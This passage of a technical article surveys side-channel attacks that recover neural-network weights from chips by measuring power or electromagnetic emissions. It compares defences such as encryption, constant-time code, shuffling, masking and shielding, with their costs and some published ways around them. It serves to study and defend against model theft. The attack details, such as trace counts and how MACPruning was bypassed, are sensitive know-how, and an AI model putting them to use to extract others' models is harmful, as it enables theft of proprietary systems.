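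Some of the researchers making these criticisms also worked on the studies they criticize. Lejla Batina is an author of both the 2019 study and the new one, and she, Peter Horvath and Yuval Yarom also worked on *BarraCUDA*. The group have published their code and urge others to test whole trained networks without correcting the attacker's mistakes. A search in early December 2026 found no published reply, but the paper had appeared only the month before.

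### Integer networks on slow chips

The simulation used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are common on GPUs. Qaiss and colleagues say that networks using integers may be easier to attack, but did not test any.

Integers avoid the rounding problem as long as the chip can store the full running total. Two neighbouring weights then always give different totals unless the input is zero. For example, adding 2 to 456 gives 458, while adding 3 gives 459. Signs may also be easier to recover, because changing an integer's sign normally changes many of its stored bits. In 8 bits, 3 is 00000011, with two 1s, and −3 is 11111101, with seven.

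Other difficulties would remain. A deep layer's inputs would still vary less than an early layer's, and storing them as 8-bit integers limits them to at most 256 values. On the GPU that *BarraCUDA* attacked, the deeper integer layers also combined four weights in each running total. A simple microcontroller that performs one multiplication at a time would avoid this last problem.

Measurements from microcontrollers also contain much less noise. When Fillo and colleagues measured the power consumption of a Cortex-M4, the noise was two to three times the difference caused by one additional 1 bit. With 200,000 traces, the simulated attack produced a working copy of the small image network even when the noise was four times that difference.

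However, recording that many traces on a slow chip could take months. The layer sizes of the small image network imply about 39 million multiplications per photograph. The ARM chip that Batina and colleagues attacked needed about 1.6 microseconds per multiplication. At that speed, one photograph would take about a minute, and 200,000 would take nearly five months. A smaller network or a chip with floating-point hardware would reduce the time considerably.

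## Which defences work against which channel, and what do they cost?

The combined attack recovers a network layer by layer, and each step depends on the earlier ones. A defence that blocks one step can therefore protect every later layer too, if the attacker has no other way to get the same information.

| Defence | What it hides | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | Weights in memory | Everything during the computation |
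| Constant-time code | Durations that depend on the data | Signal strength, number of operations |
| Shuffling | The moment when the chip uses each weight | Number of neurons, type of activation function |
| Masking | The values that the chip calculates with | Architecture, and the values if the attacker combines several measurements |
| Metal shielding | Emissions at a distance | Emissions beside an opened chip |

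### Why encrypting the weights is not enough

A manufacturer can encrypt the weights in memory and disable memory readout, which stops a thief from copying them directly from memory. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt each weight before multiplying by it, and the product then affects the emissions just as it would on an unprotected chip. Correlation analysis targets that product, so it works no matter how the chip stores its weights.

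Encrypting the hardware design has the same limitation. Kurian and colleagues cite Gongye's group, who recovered weights from a commercial accelerator despite its encrypted design.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could keep the unencrypted weights off the chip. However, in 2021 Méndez Real and Salvador considered the extra computation too great to be practical.

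### Constant-time code

Constant-time code takes the same number of clock cycles whatever the data. It prevents an attacker from identifying an activation function by its duration, or from learning the sign of a neuron's sum from how long ReLU takes.

Maji and colleagues wrote such code for the three processors they had attacked. Floating-point multiplications had varied in duration because the software adjusted every result to fit the standard format. The group divided all the weights in a layer by one power of two, chosen to suit the largest weight, and stored the results as fixed-point numbers. If the largest weight lies between 1 and 2, for example, the weights 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25. Each stored weight takes three bytes instead of four.

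The change made two of the three processors faster. These are the clock cycles for 25 multiplications and additions:

| Processor | Standard floating-point code | Constant-time code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 | 25% slower |
| Arm Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 | 3.7 times as fast |
| Custom RISC-V chip | 7,530 | 209 | 36 times as fast |

The two faster chips can multiply 32-bit integers in one cycle, which fixed-point code can use directly. Networks that already use integers would not get this gain, and the constant-time integer ReLU takes more cycles than the ordinary one. Small weights also lose precision in fixed point. A weight about 1,000 times smaller than the largest in its layer keeps roughly 13 significant bits instead of 24, which is still more than a 16-bit floating-point number has.

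This constant-time code stops the group's own timing attack but not correlation analysis. Their correlation analysis of the constant-time multiplication recovered the weight's sign from the most significant byte of the product and the weight's size from the least significant byte. The strength of the signal still reveals the sign of the sum in their constant-time ReLU.

### Shuffling the multiplications

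Correlation analysis compares the same moment across many traces. Shuffling randomly reorders a neuron's multiplications on each run, so a given moment rarely corresponds to the same weight. With 16 multiplications, the one the attacker is targeting falls at that moment in only one run out of 16, and the correlation drops to about a sixteenth. The number of traces needed grows with the square of this reduction, so the attacker needs about 256 times as many. For a neuron with 200 inputs, the factor would be 40,000, and an attack that needed 200 traces would need 8 million.

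Some designs build the shuffling into the processor. In tests of *BlackJack*, correlation analysis of 16 shuffled weights always ranked a wrong candidate highest. A network built from the wrongly recovered weights classified 11.7 percent of inputs correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for the original.

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) modifies Ibex, a widely used open-source processor core, to run a loop's repetitions in random order. Shuffling hundreds of repetitions at once would need a lot of circuitry, so the core starts at a random point and shuffles small blocks. With blocks of four, it might run repetitions 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on.

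In electromagnetic measurements of a sum of 16 products, each weight on the unprotected core took between 22 and about 1,100 traces to recover. On the protected core, a realistic attacker, who has to recover the weights in order, could recover only the first weight with a million traces. With blocks of four, that weight took 50,000 traces instead of 213, which is close to the 256-fold increase that the simple calculation predicts.

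Some results are less reassuring. With blocks of eight, which should shuffle more thoroughly, the first weight took only 5,238 traces to recover. Narkthong and Xu deliberately used a simple random number generator with a fixed starting value to test the design under poor conditions, but this does not explain why the larger blocks did worse on that weight. An attacker who already knew the earlier weights recovered ten of the 16 weights with blocks of four, and four of them with blocks of eight. The last weight took only about 1,100 to 2,200 traces, because reordering the additions does not change the final total.

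Longer loops are safer. From 48 repetitions upwards, both block sizes worked equally well, and loops in real networks usually have hundreds.

PermuteV needed 4 to 6 percent more of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small units that perform its logic. Narkthong and Xu describe the slowdown as negligible because the number of instructions in each loop stays the same. Their earlier design, ShuffleV, reorders individual instructions and inserts dummy ones, which made programs 13.7 to 41.8 percent slower and the core about 23 percent larger. Both designs require a new chip, but ShuffleV runs existing software unchanged, while PermuteV requires a modified compiler.

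Software can also do the shuffling, but it must then generate the random order itself. That calculation may leak the order, which would let an attacker undo the shuffle. *Make Shuffling Great Again* therefore proposes a side-channel-resistant version of the Fisher-Yates algorithm, the standard way to shuffle a list.

None of this hides the architecture. An attacker can still count the neurons, and *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that shuffling a neuron's multiplications does not stop the attacker from timing its activation function.

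### Random delays and skipped operations

Desynchronisation keeps operations in the same order but varies their timing between runs, for example by adding random delays. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) explains that this makes traces harder to align. The better the attacker's alignment method, the less protection desynchronisation therefore gives. In the *BarraCUDA* experiments, aligning traces that varied naturally in timing took a day or two, and the attack then succeeded.

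MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025, skips some of the multiplications in the first layer. It always processes the important pixels of the input image, to limit the loss of accuracy, and skips a random selection of the others. An attacker who doesn't know which multiplications were skipped should be unable to predict the running total. In theory, the number of traces needed for an attack grows exponentially.

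*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) found that the traces reveal which pixels the program skips. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. These branches take different numbers of clock cycles and look different on a trace. The group used this to remove the effect of the skipping, then applied ordinary correlation analysis. On a small multilayer perceptron running on a Cortex-M4, they targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the first layer and recovered 96 percent of the important ones.

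MACPruning was designed to block correlation analysis, but it created a timing leak that let the attacker make that analysis work again. Casalino and colleagues attacked their own version, built from the published description, because Ding's group had not released their code. They argue that a version without branches would also be vulnerable, because it would still treat important and unimportant weights differently.

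### How masking works

Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, called shares, that reveal nothing individually. In a toy example, numbers wrap around after 99, so that 118 becomes 18 and −24 becomes 76. A neuron has inputs of 30 and 12 and weights of 1 and −1, which gives a weighted sum of 18. The chip chooses random numbers, say 57 and 81, as the first shares. The second shares must then be 73 and 31, because 57 + 73 wraps around to 30 and 81 + 31 wraps around to 12. The chip calculates a weighted sum for each set of shares and repeats the process with new random numbers on the next run:

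| Run | First shares | Their weighted sum | Second shares | Their weighted sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 and 81 | 76 | 73 and 31 | 42 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 and 64 | 41 | 25 and 48 | 77 | 18 |

The total is always correct, but each share and each partial sum is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whichever of the two weights the neuron uses. An attacker who knows the inputs can no longer predict the numbers the chip stores, and correlation analysis needs those predictions.

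Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, built the first masked hardware for neural networks, for a binary network that recognises handwritten digits on an FPGA. The additions were relatively easy to mask, because the chip can add up each set of shares separately. The activation function was harder, because it depends on the sign of the total, and combining the shares would reveal that total. They therefore used a chain of 19 small lookup tables to work out the sign by processing one bit position at a time, with a new random bit at every step.

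They also found a leak that does not normally occur in encryption. Many ciphers use numbers that wrap around, as in the example, but neural networks use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. If a pixel has a value of 200 and the first share is a random number from 0 to 255, the second share is negative only when the random number exceeds 200, which happens about 21 percent of the time. For a pixel value of 50, it is negative about 80 percent of the time, so the sign of the share reveals information about the pixel. The group calculated the sign with circuits that produce every bit together with its opposite, which keeps the power consumption nearly constant, but they could still distinguish the two signs after about 40,000 traces.

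### How well masking holds up

Dubey and colleagues tested their design by measuring its power consumption. An attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off, but failed even with 100,000 when they were on. The margin is smaller for the additions, because finding four binary weights from them in the unprotected design had taken about 45,000 traces.

An attacker can also combine information from both shares, which is called a second-order attack. One way is to test whether the spread of the measurements, rather than their average, depends on the secret. This worked on the masked activation function after about 3,700 traces. The group ran this attack to confirm that 100,000 traces had been enough to test the ordinary attack fairly. They note that splitting values into more shares would make second-order attacks harder, that their board had little noise, and that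 every attack would need more traces on a real device.

*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the network to use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. The problem with negative shares therefore doesn't arise.

Masking also depends on the shares leaking independently of each other, which the hardware may not ensure. Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues showed in *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024) that heat can undermine this independence. When an alternating input heated an FPGA running the ModuloNET design, they found leakage that an ordinary first-order attack could exploit. Heating the chip from outside had a similar effect. A design that is correct in theory can therefore still leak under conditions its developers did not test.

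### What masking costs

Masking requires more calculations, random numbers and memory. Its costs vary widely because some designs do the extra work one step at a time and others add circuits to do it in parallel:

| Design | Running time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, partial masking on an FPGA | 3,192 cycles became 7,248 (2.3 times) | 2.7 times as many lookup tables |
| The same group's later design, full masking on an FPGA | 3.5% longer | 5.9 times the chip area |
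| A design based on threshold implementation, a related form of masking | Not comparable | 64% more chip area, 5.5 times overhead in energy |
| Software masking for embedded devices | About 2 to 5 times as long | Random numbers for every run |

The MaskedNet figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract seems to swap them, giving a 2.8-fold increase in running time and a 2.3-fold increase in area. The figures for the next two designs come from the overview in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure*, which also reports that the MaskedNet group later reduced the overhead of full masking further.

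The software design comes from *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022). It consists of masked versions of the operations a network needs, with a proof that they remain secure when combined. A manufacturer could use it without designing a new chip, but a network that takes 0.5 seconds per image would then take 1 to 2.5 seconds. That might be acceptable in a medical sensor that takes a reading every minute, but not in a camera that has to react immediately.

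Despite its overhead, masking does not hide the architecture, because the layers still run one after another and the time each one takes depends on its size. Masking the weights may still be worthwhile for a model with a standard published architecture, since that architecture is already public.

### Protecting a chip that cannot change

Most of these defences need new circuits, special instructions or control over the order of operations. Kurian and colleagues point out that the Google Edge TPU offers none of these. It cannot even execute an if-then instruction, so programs on it cannot branch at random.

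One defence is to train several interchangeable versions of each layer, with different weights, and use a randomly chosen version of each layer on every run. Two versions of each of ten layers give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The training objective rewards differences between the versions, because versions with nearly the same weights would leak nearly the same signal.

They measured the effect with the usual leakage test, using fixed and random inputs and counting a score above 4.5 as leakage. In a small digit classifier, two versions per layer reduced the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. They attribute this high score to the inputs, which the defence does not hide, so it is not evidence that the first layer's weights remain exposed.

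With eight versions and much stronger differences between them, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, although its peak was still slightly above that. This test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. Scores from a real leak grow with the square root of the number of traces, so they would have been about 2.2 times as high with 100,000. The group did not try to extract any weights, and a lower score means that an attack would be harder but doesn't show that it would fail.

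Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points in the networks for which the group report full overheads, but inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long. This is partly because the chip requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, so it must calculate every version and keep only one result. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet, the layers that *BarraCUDA* attacked, still made the whole network 3.2 times slower.

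### GPUs, shielding and limits on queries

For attacks with a probe next to a GPU, Horvath and colleagues recommend masking or shuffling, but they tested neither. Shuffling may be difficult to apply, because Kurian and colleagues argue that existing methods assume a processor that performs operations one after another, and so do not suit GPUs and TPUs. Masking avoids this problem in principle, but it would add computation to a chip that people buy for its speed.

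How well shielding works depends on where the attacker is. Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would solve the problem of far-field leakage, such as the emissions they detected a metre from a desktop GPU. It offers much less protection against someone who owns the device and can remove the metal. A server owner worried about visitors could therefore rely on shielding, but a camera manufacturer could not, because its customers can open the camera.

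Limiting queries works best against the attacks that need the most traces. If a device ran its network once per second, collecting the 20 million traces that the hardest weights in *BarraCUDA* required would take about 230 days, but collecting the 200 traces for one weight on a simple microcontroller would take less than four minutes. The limit must allow normal use, and many products that process video run their networks several times per second.

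### Protection in commercial products

None of these studies identifies a common inference library or AI chip that ships with masking or shuffling for neural networks. The closest example is X-Cube-AI, whose constant-time ReLU did not stop Coqueret's group from reading which neurons were active. Researchers have also extracted information from networks running on Arm's CMSIS-NN and Nvidia's TensorRT, and they did not report any built-in protection in either.

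According to Narkthong and Xu, most edge processors already have dedicated circuits that protect common encryption algorithms such as AES from side-channel attacks. A device may therefore protect the key that encrypts its stored weights much better than it does the weights while it uses them.
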